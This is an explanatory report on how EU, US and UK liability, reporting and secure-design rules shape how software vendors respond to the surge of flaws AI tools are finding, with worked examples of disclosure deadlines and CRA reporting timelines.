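# How liability, reporting and secure-design rules shape vendors' response to AI-discovered software flaws

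## How software flaws are found and reported, and what AI has changed

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is an error in a program, or in the hardware it runs on, that an attacker could use to steal data, take over a machine or stop it working. Large programs nearly always contain some. The vendor, which sells or supplies the product, learns of them from its own engineers, outside researchers, customers or the damage after an attack. Repairs have been governed largely by custom, with researchers setting deadlines and vendors trying to meet them. Governments are now adding legal duties, at a time when AI tools find flaws in existing software faster than vendors can fix them. Whether those duties make customers safer depends on details of timing and knowledge, which are easiest to see by following one flaw from start to finish.

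### From discovery to installation

Suppose a file-sharing program that companies run on their own servers has an old function that answers requests without checking who sent them. A researcher spots the function, either directly or with an AI tool. To confirm the suspected flaw, someone has to show that an outsider can reach the function and do harm through it. Many suspected flaws fail this test because another part of the program blocks the attack.

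Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher then reports the flaw privately to the vendor and publishes it after a fix or after a set period, commonly 90 days. Immediate publication would reveal the flaw to attackers before a fix existed, while a promise of permanent secrecy would let the vendor delay the fix for years. When a vendor never answers, the researcher can turn to an external coordinator, which Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, describes as a go-between for the two sides.

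The vendor's engineers then change the code and ship an update, called a patch, or switch off the faulty function while they work on a better fix. It can be hard to agree that a flaw is gone. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for serious flaws in widely used products, often goes back and forth with a vendor several times over a single report before they agree on whether the flaw is fixed.

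An organisation authorised to number flaws, typically the product's vendor or a security research group, gives a flaw a public identifier and a short description in a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record. Many records also carry a severity score from 0 to 10. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset that draws on the CVE Program's files, classes scores from 7.0 as high and from 9.0 as critical. A vendor can also make a silent fix, which means including the repair in a routine update without disclosing that a security flaw existed. Customers then have no special reason to install the update quickly.

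Finally, the customer has to install the patch. Security specialists call the time between the release of a fix and its installation the "patch gap". During that gap, the patch can help an attacker, who compares the old code with the new to work out what changed.

### The 90-day convention gives way

In November 2026, two prominent finders of software flaws changed their disclosure deadlines within three days of each other. Since 2021, Project Zero had given vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and customers up to 30 more to install the fix. It now publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not a fix is ready, and will cut that period to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The AI company Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to search other people's software for flaws, will publish high- and critical-severity flaws after 30 days and all others after 45, for reports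 it sends from 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension if the vendor is making progress, and sets a seven-day target for flaws that attackers are already using.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) traces the older disclosure norms to the assumptions that people would write fixes at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. AI models now help write fixes, and if one model can find a flaw, another probably can too. A vendor that takes three months to act on a private report can therefore no longer count on the flaw staying private.

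The two finders disagree about whether to withhold technical details once a patch exists. Anthropic will still wait 30 days before it releases full details, to give customers time to install the patch. Silvanovich considers such a delay pointless, even harmful, because attackers with AI can recover the details from the patch almost at once and the delay gives customers a false sense of secrecy. The evidence on attackers tends to support Silvanovich. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's threat analysts attribute this year's growth in attacks mainly to the rapid use of serious flaws that vendors had already patched, rather than to a surge in previously unknown ones. Anthropic's delay may still hold back attackers who lack the tools or patience to analyze a patch.

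Vendors that Project Zero consulted warned that a very short deadline would push them to repair flaws reported by Project Zero ahead of worse flaws reported by others. They said such a deadline might also lead vendors who saw no chance of meeting it to stop trying. Project Zero phased in its deadlines partly for these reasons. A statutory deadline backed by a fine could distort a vendor's priorities in the same way.

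### Why old software holds so many flaws

Few people looked for flaws in most programs, because searching by hand takes a specialist who understands the code and the habits of attackers, and such people are scarce. They tended to work on browsers, phones and operating systems, where a flaw affected millions of users. A billing system that a small supplier sold to hospitals in 2009 attracted little attention from researchers or from most attackers, who also had limited time to search by hand.

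Vendors meanwhile had reasons to leave old code alone. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls the result "technical debt" in the NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*. The term refers to a backlog of costly technical problems that builds up when organisations put short-term gains ahead of resilient products. Melissa Hathaway, a former White House adviser on cybersecurity, similarly blames the debt on decades of rapid deployment in an article whose abstract appears in Schneier (2026), *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*. Hathaway singles out legacy systems that vendors no longer support. There may be nobody to fix a confirmed flaw in those systems.

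AI tools have found old flaws even in heavily scrutinized software. eWeek's *‘Patch Wave’ Warning* (2026) lists a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and a 17-year-old one in its relative FreeBSD, both found by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model. The security firm Theori found "Copy Fail" after about an hour of scanning with its own AI tool. This flaw gives an attacker full control of every major version of Linux shipped since 2017, and details of how to exploit it became public before all Linux distributors had issued a patch.

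Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. That pace might not last. In *Significant raise of reports*, a post on the Linux news site LWN, rgmoore (2026) discusses another reader's suspicion that people now report bugs faster than programmers write them, which would shrink a long backlog. rgmoore adds that this would require new code to face the same scrutiny before it enters a program. This is conjecture between two forum users, but it matters for the law because rules that suit clearing a backlog once may not suit a permanently high rate of reports.

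### The numbers for 2026

Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the count of CVE records for 2026 passed 100,000 by the middle of November. Epoch AI's data show 47,801 for all of 2025. The monthly count rose from 4,275 in January 2026 to 17,223 in November. In February, FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, had a median forecast of 59,427 for the year, which it raised to about 66,000 in June, according to Salivio (2026) in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*. The actual count passed the June forecast in September.

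As the number of records has grown, the share scored high or critical has also risen, from about two-fifths in October 2025 to half in October 2026, though many of those scores come from the vendors themselves.

CVE totals are a rough measure because they count flaws by publication date, not discovery date, and depend on who may issue records and how freely they do so. The Linux kernel project gained that authority in 2024 and began assigning CVE numbers to thousands of bug fixes, which raised the totals for that year and the next. The public scoreboard Zero Day Clock attributes part of the long-run growth to the increase in issuers. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), on the blog of the Asia-Pacific internet registry, also mentions issuers working through old backlogs and open-source projects only now coming under sustained scrutiny. Jericho (2026), in *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers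 Mean?*, estimates that at least 4,000 of the 2025 records do not describe distinct flaws. These factors do not come close to explaining a fourfold rise within eleven months. AI-assisted searching is the most likely cause of most of it. FIRST's researchers also attributed the rise to changes in how people find and report flaws, and saw no broad decline in software quality.

It is less clear whether attacks have increased as fast as discoveries. Google's analysts counted 141 flaws that became public and were exploited between January and August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate therefore rose by about two-thirds, while the number of CVE records for January to August was about 85 per cent higher than a year earlier. Yet Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that experts had seen no rise in exploitation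 to match the surge in discoveries. Attacks may lag behind discoveries, since the steepest growth in records came after August.

The NCSC had given its warning in May. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* quotes Whitehouse's advice to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates across every layer of an organisation's technology as many hidden flaws are found at once. The agency recommended starting with internet-facing systems and automating updates where possible. It also cautioned that some legacy technology may no longer be viable if it can't be secured. By November its chief executive, Richard Horne, cited large vendors fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update.

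### Confirmed flaws and raw findings

AI tools also produce many unchecked findings, which need separate treatment because they may be duplicates, harmless bugs or misreadings of the code. Under Anthropic's policy, a human researcher generally reviews each report before it goes out under the deadlines above. The shorter timelines do not cover unreviewed output, such as that of OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from that scanner, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

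The difference between a raw finding and a confirmed flaw matters legally to a vendor. If a scanner sends a company 5,000 raw findings, of which 300 are real, a duty that begins when the vendor "knows" of a flaw might begin when the findings arrive or when an engineer confirms each one. Under the second reading, a vendor can postpone the duty by delaying the check.

### Four choices and three legal instruments

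The vendor of the file-sharing program faces four choices. It can look for flaws in its own code or wait for others to report them. It can record a suspected flaw with an owner and a severity, or leave it in an engineer's notes. It can fix the flaw now, later or never. It can tell customers, the public or the authorities, or keep quiet. A flaw that the vendor has confirmed and recorded but not repaired, in a product people use, is a known unfixed flaw.

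Liability, reporting and secure-design rules all affect whether vendors look for flaws, record them and fix them. Liability requires a vendor to pay compensation, but only after someone has suffered damage. This gives the vendor a reason to look for flaws and fix them, since both reduce the chance of a claim. But it may also discourage the vendor from recording them, because a dated entry showing that the company knew about a flaw and did nothing could be a claimant's best evidence.

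Reporting duties require the vendor to notify an authority or its customers within a set time. Under a knowledge trigger, that time starts when the vendor learns of a flaw, and under an exploitation trigger, it starts when the vendor learns that attackers are using one. Both triggers depend on what the vendor knows, so a company that avoids looking for flaws has less to report. A company that fears a penalty may instead report everything to the authority, including flaws it has not confirmed.

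A secure-by-design duty requires the vendor to build and maintain the product to a security standard, whether or not anyone attacks it. Before any harm has occurred, a regulator can ask how the vendor tests its code, which directly affects the vendor's decision to look for flaws. The duty is hard to apply to legacy products, which vendors designed before the standard existed and may be unable to bring up to it at a reasonable cost. The European Union uses liability, reporting and secure-design rules, divided between its Cyber Resilience Act and its new Product Liability Directive.

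### Who decides and who pays

The case for any of these rules is that vendors decide how to handle flaws, while others bear most of the harm. Only the vendor of a closed commercial product has the source code and the means to ship an official repair, so it makes all four choices. Attacks mainly harm the companies that run the software and the people who depend on those companies. Buyers can compare prices and features, but they can rarely judge how well a vendor hunts for flaws, so a vendor gains little extra business by doing it carefully.

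Suppose a repair would cost the vendor $300,000, the unrepaired flaw exposes customers to expected losses of $3 million, and the vendor expects an attack to cost it $100,000 in future sales. The vendor would then save money by leaving the flaw alone, even though the repair would spare customers ten times its cost in expected losses.

British officials describe the real market in similar terms. Whitehouse wrote in 2025 that the industry knows how to build secure products but that commercial incentives to do so "are not sufficient", and the government has since announced plans to consult on liability for insecure products. In ITPro's *NCSC CTO says what everyone is thinking about software security*, Gareth Pritchard of the security firm Sapphire doubted that market forces would clear the debt while company boards treat security as a one-off project. These judgements come from people with a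 stake in security spending and don't measure the size of the gap.

Customers also contribute to security failures. Horne's complaint about doing "tech on the cheap" was aimed at organisations that run systems after support has ended, and the NCSC finds that even state-linked attackers often get in through flaws that already had a patch. A rule that made vendors liable for every loss would give customers less reason to install patches promptly.

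Several kinds of evidence bear on how vendors respond to such rules. Statutes and enforcement cases establish which event starts a duty and the penalty for breaching it, but not how vendors react. Economic models predict what a company that minimises its own costs would do under a given rule, and are only as reliable as their assumptions about those costs. Statistical studies can compare how fast vendors patch under different conditions, but they miss silent fixes, which leave no record. Interviews provide better evidence of motive, but they cover small groups of people who may prefer to describe themselves as conscientious. The conduct of vendors in 2026 is the only direct evidence of how they behave at the present volume of discoveries, and much of it is not public. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) examines the programme that gives selected companies access to Anthropic's Mythos model,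 and points out that flaws which partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and patch quietly never appear in Anthropic's public ledger.

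## European Union rules on reporting, secure design and compensation

The European Union's reporting and secure-design rules are in the *Cyber Resilience Act* (CRA), adopted in 2024. As a regulation, it binds companies directly in every member state. It covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or a network, such as routers, factory controllers and phone apps, wherever the vendor has its headquarters. The legal term for the vendor is "manufacturer", which includes a company selling someone else's product under its own name. The CRA excludes medical devices, cars, certified aviation products and most services that run only on the vendor's own computers. Medium-sized and larger cloud providers instead come under NIS2, a 2022 directive on the security of organisations that run important systems.

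The CRA's reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026, and its design and repair duties apply from 11 December 2027. Several disputed points depend on guidance that the European Commission published on 27 July 2026. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day expects the national authorities that enforce the CRA to follow it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026*, 2026). Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the CRA.

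### When a vendor must report

A vendor must report an actively exploited vulnerability, meaning there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw in a system without the owner's permission. It must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into the vendor's update channel.

When attackers exploit a flaw, the vendor must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the attacks and a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. For a severe incident, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

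According to *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the early warning requires little more than the vendor's name, the product and a title for the report. In the 72-hour report, the vendor must describe in general terms the flaw, the attack and what users can do about it, but can leave the severity and impact until the final report. Vendors can automate their internal paperwork, but ENISA planned no interface through which their systems could file reports automatically. That would matter to a company with hundreds of reports to file, though few companies will have that many flaws under attack at once.

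A vendor does not have to report a flaw that only an AI scan has found, however dangerous it is. A recital of the CRA, one of the numbered explanations that precede the binding articles, exempts flaws that people discover in good-faith testing. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard also concludes in *CRA reporting obligations* that the deadline starts to run only when there is reliable evidence of an attack. The EU therefore requires reports of exploited flaws, whereas some governments outside it require reports of known flaws. A vendor can run an AI tool over all its old code without creating any reporting deadlines, which removes one reason not to look. But a vendor that has confirmed 300 flaws and repaired none of them also does not have to tell the authorities. It may report them voluntarily, though cyberresilienceact.eu (2026), an independent guide to the law, notes that the reporting platform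 opened without that function.

### What counts as being aware

The CRA does not define awareness. Under the July guidance, a vendor is aware once an initial assessment has given it a reasonable degree of certainty that attackers are using the flaw. The wording matches existing EU rules on personal data breaches, and Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that the Commission wants vendors to read the term in line with those rules and with NIS2. *Developing guidelines for the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), by the technology lobby group DIGITALEUROPE, had already called for alignment with the data-breach guidelines.

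The test gives engineers time to check a claim before the reporting deadline starts to run, which should reduce reports of attacks that never happened. It also allows vendors to be slow in making that first check. cyberresilienceact.eu points out in *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* that the platform opened without a field for when the vendor became aware of an exploited flaw. The vendor has to prove that time from its own records, and an authority that suspects delay would have to ask for them.

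Not looking for attacks can also delay a vendor's duty to report them. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the CRA does not oblige a vendor to search its past products for signs of exploitation. A company that never examines customers' crash reports or logs will learn of attacks later, so its deadlines will start later. However, a customer's complaint or a newspaper article can also start the deadlines, and if an outsider reports an exploited flaw to a national authority, that authority must inform the vendor without undue delay.

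The Commission's guidance settles two further questions about scope, according to a separate note by Addleshaw Goddard. A vendor need not report a flaw if it knew before 11 September 2026 that attackers were using it, but must report if it knew only of the flaw and learns of the attacks later. When a flaw is in a component that many companies use, such as an open-source library, a vendor must report it only if attackers have exploited it in that vendor's own product. This spares the authorities many reports about one library, but each vendor must judge within hours whether an attack on a competitor's product also works on its own, which leaves some latitude to a vendor that would rather not report.

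### A router with a flaw found by AI

A hypothetical home router has been on sale in the EU since 2019. On 1 October 2026, an AI tool finds a flaw in its remote-administration page, and the vendor's engineers confirm it. A customer later sends evidence of a break-in. The engineers check it, and at 09:00 on 21 October they are reasonably certain that attackers are using the flaw.

| Date | Event | What the CRA requires |
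|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2026 | AI tool finds the flaw | No report |
| 21 October, 09:00 | Vendor becomes aware of attacks | The 24-hour and 72-hour periods begin |
| 22 October, 09:00 | | Early warning due |
| 24 October, 09:00 | | Fuller notification due |
| 10 November | Vendor releases a fix | The 14-day period begins |
| 24 November | | Final report due |

Once the vendor becomes aware of the attacks, it must inform affected users as well as the authorities. The CRA sets no deadline in hours for informing users, but if the vendor is slow, the national authorities may tell them directly. Between 1 and 21 October, the vendor had no duty under the CRA to notify its customers, although it knew that their routers were open to attack.

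If the vendor in the example told users on 25 October to switch off remote administration, that would count as a mitigating measure, and the final report would be due on 8 November, two days before the fix. If the vendor offered neither a fix nor a workaround, perhaps because it stopped supporting the router in 2024, the 14-day period would never begin and no final report would be due, though the authorities could still ask for an interim report. As the law stands in 2026, the CRA would also not require the vendor to repair the router.

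### Who sees a report

Vendors file reports on a single platform that ENISA runs. Each report goes simultaneously to ENISA and to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) of the country where the vendor makes most of its decisions about product security. Vendors based outside the EU generally report to the CSIRT of the country where their authorised representative is established. The CSIRT that receives the report forwards it without delay to the CSIRTs of the other member states where the product is on sale. Each CSIRT also gives its country's market surveillance authority, which enforces the CRA, the information it needs.

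Sharing a report on an unfixed flaw more widely gives attackers more chances to steal it, so the CRA lets a CSIRT hold a report back in exceptional circumstances. The CSIRT must have justified cybersecurity grounds and may delay only for as long as strictly necessary. The recitals allow this, for example, when a coordinated disclosure is already under way, or when the vendor expects to finish a fix shortly and wider sharing before then would do more harm than good. The vendor can ask for the delay. The CSIRT must immediately tell ENISA why it is withholding the report and when it will release it. A separate Commission regulation, which ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform* (2026) cites as Delegated Regulation 2026/881, sets the detailed conditions.

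In rarer cases ENISA itself receives only an outline. The vendor must state in its 72-hour notification that at least one of three conditions applies: the flaw has been exploited only in the country receiving the report, sharing would harm that country's essential interests, or sharing would create an imminent high risk. The Commission must assess by September 2028 whether the delays have kept CSIRTs from learning of attacks in time.

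These rules do not make vendors' reports public. ENISA adds a flaw to the European vulnerability database only after a fix or workaround exists and the vendor agrees. The reporting duty therefore gives governments early notice of attacks, while most customers, those not already affected, depend on what the vendor chooses to tell them.

### Fines and the protection for those who report

Missing a reporting deadline or breaching the design and repair requirements can bring the CRA's highest fines, up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. Giving an authority misleading information in reply to a request can bring a fine of up to €5 million or 1 per cent of turnover. Small companies must still report, but TechInformed notes that authorities cannot fine them for missing the 24-hour deadline. Addleshaw Goddard suggests that the power to order a product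 off the EU market may worry vendors more than any fine.

On the wording of the CRA, however, these fines are not yet available. Only the reporting duty and the chapter on the bodies that certify products apply early. Everything else, including the article on penalties, applies from 11 December 2027. A vendor that ignores an exploited flaw this winter would therefore break a binding duty without risking a fine under the CRA. A court could decide that some of the surrounding articles must apply early along with the reporting duty, since ENISA has already opened the reporting platform under one of them. Extending that reasoning to fines would be harder, because penalties need a clear legal basis.

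A clause in Article 17 meant to reassure vendors provides that "the mere act of notification" does not increase the liability of whoever reports, whether the report is compulsory or voluntary. Under the text, the clause also applies from December 2027.

Even then, the protection is narrow. It prevents a court or regulator from treating the filing of a report as a reason for heavier liability. The flaw, the delay in fixing it and the weak testing that let it through all remain open to challenge, and the report may draw the regulator's attention to them. The clause does not bar a claimant from asking the vendor for its copy of the report as evidence. It mentions notifications to the authorities but not the notices that vendors must send to users, which are much more likely to reach a claimant's lawyer. Article 17 therefore gives a vendor deciding whether to report voluntarily little beyond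 the assurance that filing alone won't increase its liability.

### What older products escape

The CRA's reporting duty applies in full to products that a vendor first supplied in the EU before 11 December 2027, even if the vendor has ended support. Its design and repair duties apply to those products only if someone substantially modifies them on or after that date. A vendor could therefore have to tell ENISA that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its 2015 product but have no obligation under the CRA to fix the flaw.

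The dividing line applies differently to hardware and software. Each unit of a hardware product counts separately, so a router designed in 2019 that first goes on sale in January 2028 must meet the new requirements and already have all its security patches. The vendor may not have to redesign it. Orrick reports that under the guidance a vendor can rely on the router's existing protections if a documented risk assessment shows they are adequate.

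The Commission treats a program as reaching the market when the vendor first supplies it, and later downloads of the same version as further supply of the same product. A new version counts as newly reaching the market only if it is a substantial modification. On this reading, a supplier could keep selling its 2009 billing system to hospitals into the 2030s, with routine updates, without ever coming under the design and repair duties. Much of the old code in which AI tools are now finding flaws could stay outside the CRA in this way.

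Much then depends on the meaning of "substantial modification", which the CRA defines as a later change that affects a product's compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose. If ordinary patches qualified, vendors would have a strong reason not to patch old products. The Commission's guidance mostly prevents this. As quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin, it excludes a security update that leaves the purpose unchanged and adds no new risks, even if the update involves "significant technical changes". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* reports that an industry coalition welcomed the final text for reducing the burden on routine fixes.

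Some repairs could still count as substantial modifications. Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of an update that adds externally reachable interfaces or materially changes data flows, where the original risk assessment did not foresee the change. Replacing a router's insecure local administration page with a cloud service might fit that description and also be the best available repair. Orrick adds that modifying a pre-2027 product does not require the vendor to bring the whole product up to standard, which limits the compliance burden. Vendors that want to avoid even this burden have a reason to restrict updates of old products to small patches without new features, which may be good for security.

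### Finding, recording and fixing flaws after December 2027

For products within the full regime, the CRA covers all four choices a vendor makes about flaws. The vendor must test its products effectively and regularly. It must identify and document their flaws, including any that outsiders report. It must fix flaws "without delay" in relation to the risk they pose, and provide security updates free of charge. Once an update is out, the vendor must publish a description of the flaw, its severity and what users should do.

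This last duty largely stops vendors from silently fixing flaws in the products it covers. In justified cases, they may withhold the details until users have had a chance to install the update, but they may not permanently hide that a flaw existed.

A vendor required to repair flaws "without delay" can still rank its repairs, as it must when an AI tool reports hundreds of flaws at once. According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidance calls for weighing the danger of the flaw against any genuine reason for a short wait, such as a slightly later release that would also repair other flaws. Cost, commercial strategy and the company's appetite for risk are not sufficient reasons on their own. A vendor could therefore no longer justify inaction by showing that the repair would cost it more than an attack.

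Vendors must repair flaws during a support period, which they set to reflect how long people are likely to use the product. The minimum is five years, unless the expected period of use is shorter, and the recitals list routers and operating systems among the products that will often need more. A vendor may stop repairing an old version of its software if users can move to the latest one free of charge and without extra costs, such as new hardware. The duty to report attacks continues after the support period ends.

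### The ban on selling products with known exploitable flaws

From December 2027, vendors may supply a product covered by the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) only "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively under practical operating conditions, so a bug that the rest of the program shields from attack does not count. The CRA does not define "known".

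Taken alone, the ban would discourage companies from looking for flaws. For example, a company might scan a new product's code with an AI tool, confirm 40 exploitable flaws and lose three months of sales while it makes the repairs needed to sell the product lawfully. A competitor that did no scanning could release its product on time with a similar number of flaws.

Several other provisions reduce the rival's advantage. It must test its product and keep the test reports in its technical file, which a regulator can demand. Outsiders' findings may also count against it. Sorena's *Known exploitable vulnerabilities at launch* summarises the Commission's draft guidance, which treats a flaw as known if it appeared in a public database, a researcher reported it privately, or the vendor's own tests found it. Because independent finders use AI on widely used software, a vendor that does not scan will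 often receive a report from someone who has. Once the product is on sale, a vendor must act if it has "reason to believe" the product does not comply, even without actual knowledge.

Whether these provisions outweigh the advantage depends on how much testing the authorities demand. The law requires "effective" tests, and Orrick reports that the Commission expects their frequency to match the product's risk. The CRA does not mention AI scanning. By July 2026 the EU had not officially recognised any of the technical standards that will spell out the requirements, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. A vendor could meanwhile choose a test that finds little, document it properly and claim to have complied. A regulator could answer that a test is hardly effective if it misses flaws that a cheap, widely available tool finds in an hour. That argument seems strong, but no authority can use it against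 a vendor under the CRA until December 2027.

The text does not settle whether unchecked scanner findings count as "known" flaws. A vendor may have thousands of them on release day without being able to name one exploitable flaw. If "known" means confirmed, the vendor benefits from waiting until after release to check them. The duty to document flaws and handle them effectively discourages this delay, and authorities could treat a large number of unchecked findings as evidence of poor handling.

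Neither the ban nor the testing duty applies to products that stay outside the full regime, so the CRA gives vendors no incentive to look for flaws in old, unmodified products.

### Compensation for damage

Unlike the CRA, the European Union's Product Liability Directive (PLD), *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers compensation for people who have already suffered harm. It replaces a 1985 law and makes vendors strictly liable for defective products. The injured person must show a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that the vendor was careless.

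The new rules cover products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May from 9 December. The rules are a directive, so each member state has to write them into national law, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the deadline as 9 December 2026. National versions may not be stricter or more lenient than the directive allows. Products supplied earlier stay under the old rules, so the new ones don't cover nearly all the software in use today.

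The directive expressly defines software as a product, so software companies are liable in the same way as makers of physical goods. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect or the law requires, and courts must take safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements into account. A company cannot exclude this liability in its licence terms.

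Missing updates can also make a vendor liable. A vendor can usually avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after it supplied the product. The Product Liability Directive removes this defence if the defect was caused by a lack of software updates needed to maintain safety and was within the vendor's control. A vendor has control if it is able to supply updates, even if it chooses not to. A company that ends support but keeps the source code and update servers can arguably still supply updates, so it remains exposed to some liability. People can generally bring claims for up to ten years.

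A third party's contribution to the damage, such as an attack, does not reduce the vendor's liability. The injured person's own fault, which might include ignoring an update for months, can reduce it. Users therefore still have some reason to install patches.

The directive's main limit is the kind of damage it covers. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes damage to the defective product itself, to property used exclusively for professional purposes, and to data used professionally. Only individuals can claim, although an insurer that has paid one of them can take over the claim. The directive also does not list theft or exposure of personal data as damage, though claims under data protection law remain possible.

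If attackers use the router's flaw to wipe a family's photographs, the family may have a claim under the PLD, provided its router reached the market after 8 December 2026. A dental practice that loses patient files through an identical router has no claim under the directive. The companies that run the file-sharing program from the earlier example have none either, since their losses would be ransom payments, stolen business records and days without work. If an attack injures a patient by disabling a hospital's equipment, the patient could sue the software vendor, but the hospital would have to rely on its contract or on national law. The PLD gives vendors only a weak reason to repair flaws in business software, which accounts for much of the harm that attackers do.

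### Evidence and presumptions

A consumer can rarely prove what was wrong with a program whose code only the vendor has seen. The Product Liability Directive (PLD) therefore lets a claimant who has made a plausible case ask the court to order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. The vendor's list of confirmed flaws would be an obvious request.

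If the vendor refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must do the same if the claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety requirements intended to prevent that kind of damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The vendor can rebut each of these presumptions.

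A vendor that destroys or withholds a list of flaws risks a court presuming that its product is defective. Never writing a list is safer, because a court can order a company to disclose only evidence it has. The CRA removes this advantage for products under its full regime, where failing to document known flaws is itself a breach that carries a fine and may help a claimant establish a defect.

The two laws do not start together, though, and this leaves a group of products for which the incentive is at its worst.

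| When the unit or software version first reached the EU market | CRA duty to report attacks | CRA duties to test, record and repair | PLD strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 December 2026 | Yes | Only after substantial modification | No (1985 rules) |
| 9 December 2026 to 10 December 2027 | Yes | Only after substantial modification | Yes |
| From 11 December 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Vendors will face strict liability for up to a decade for products that reach the market in the year between the two dates, while no CRA rule obliges them to keep a record of the flaws in those products. A cautious lawyer might advise such a vendor to fix flaws quickly and write down as little as possible. Quick fixes serve customers well, but sparse records make it harder for engineers to track what remains unfixed.

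### The defence that nobody could have found the flaw

A vendor escapes liability under the PLD if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered. The standard is objective, so it does not matter that the vendor had not found the flaw or could not afford to look for it. Not scanning therefore gives a vendor no protection under this defence, though it may under the CRA's ban on known flaws.

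Cheap AI scanning considerably narrows the defence that a flaw was undiscoverable. Vendors could once argue that nobody could reasonably have found a subtle error because it had survived years of expert review. AI tools have since found such errors in OpenBSD and Linux, and every product under the new directive will reach the market after those discoveries. A vendor will struggle to call a flaw undiscoverable if an ordinary AI tool of December 2026 could find it.

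The defence is harder to apply to flaws that only later, better tools can find. It refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A vendor would argue that the "or" lets it choose, so it need only prove that the flaw was undiscoverable when the product reached the market. A claimant would reply that the directive holds vendors responsible for missing updates for as long as they can supply them, so if a flaw becomes easy to find in 2029, the vendor must repair it in 2029. The claimant's reading fits the rest of the directive better, and it would give vendors a reason to rescan products already in use with each new generation of tools. National courts have yet to choose between the two readings.

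## Liability and enforcement in the United States and the United Kingdom

A dental practice or accounting firm that loses money because of a software flaw gets little from the EU's new liability rules, and would usually do no better in the United States. Congress has never passed a general law on the security of software products. Customers seeking compensation rely mostly on state contract law and on tort law, which lets people sue over wrongs other than breach of contract. Federal agencies enforce narrower rules against cheating the government, misleading investors and treating consumers unfairly.

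### Why customers rarely recover their losses

Suppose the flaw in the file-sharing program lets criminals into an American accounting firm, which loses $3 million. The firm's first obstacle is the licence it accepted on installing the program. Vendors routinely disclaim the warranties that the law would otherwise read into a sale, exclude liability in tort and cap whatever remains, often at a year's fees. If the firm pays $40,000 a year, it might recover only that much. *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025) finds that American courts routinely enforce such terms, even in standard forms that the customer could not negotiate. An express promise of security would support a contract claim, but few vendors make one. Musser cites the legal scholar Michael Scott, who in 2008 found no reported decision clearly holding a software vendor in breach of an express warranty.

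If the firm sues for negligence instead, it faces the economic loss rule. Someone who carelessly causes purely financial loss, without injuring anyone or damaging property, generally owes no compensation in tort. Courts reason that without the rule one mistake could create unlimited liability to strangers, and that parties to a contract should have bargained over the risk. Most stand-alone software can do only financial harm, such as downtime or the cost of dealing with stolen data, so the rule gives its vendors near immunity.

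The economic loss rule, which limits negligence claims for purely financial harm, varies by state. After criminals stole customer data from the retailer Target, a federal judge found that the rule did not plainly bar the claims in six of the eleven states reviewed. Courts are also more willing to let claims proceed when code causes physical injury. They have allowed suits over a heart monitor that burned a patient and a fuel-system chip that stalled a truck in an intersection.

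Customers usually bear the burden of repairs too. Intel patched a flaw in some of its processors, and customers said the patch slowed the processors by up to half. A court dismissed the customers' negligence claims under the economic loss rule. One federal agency spent 33,000 hours dealing with the 2021 flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to keep logs.

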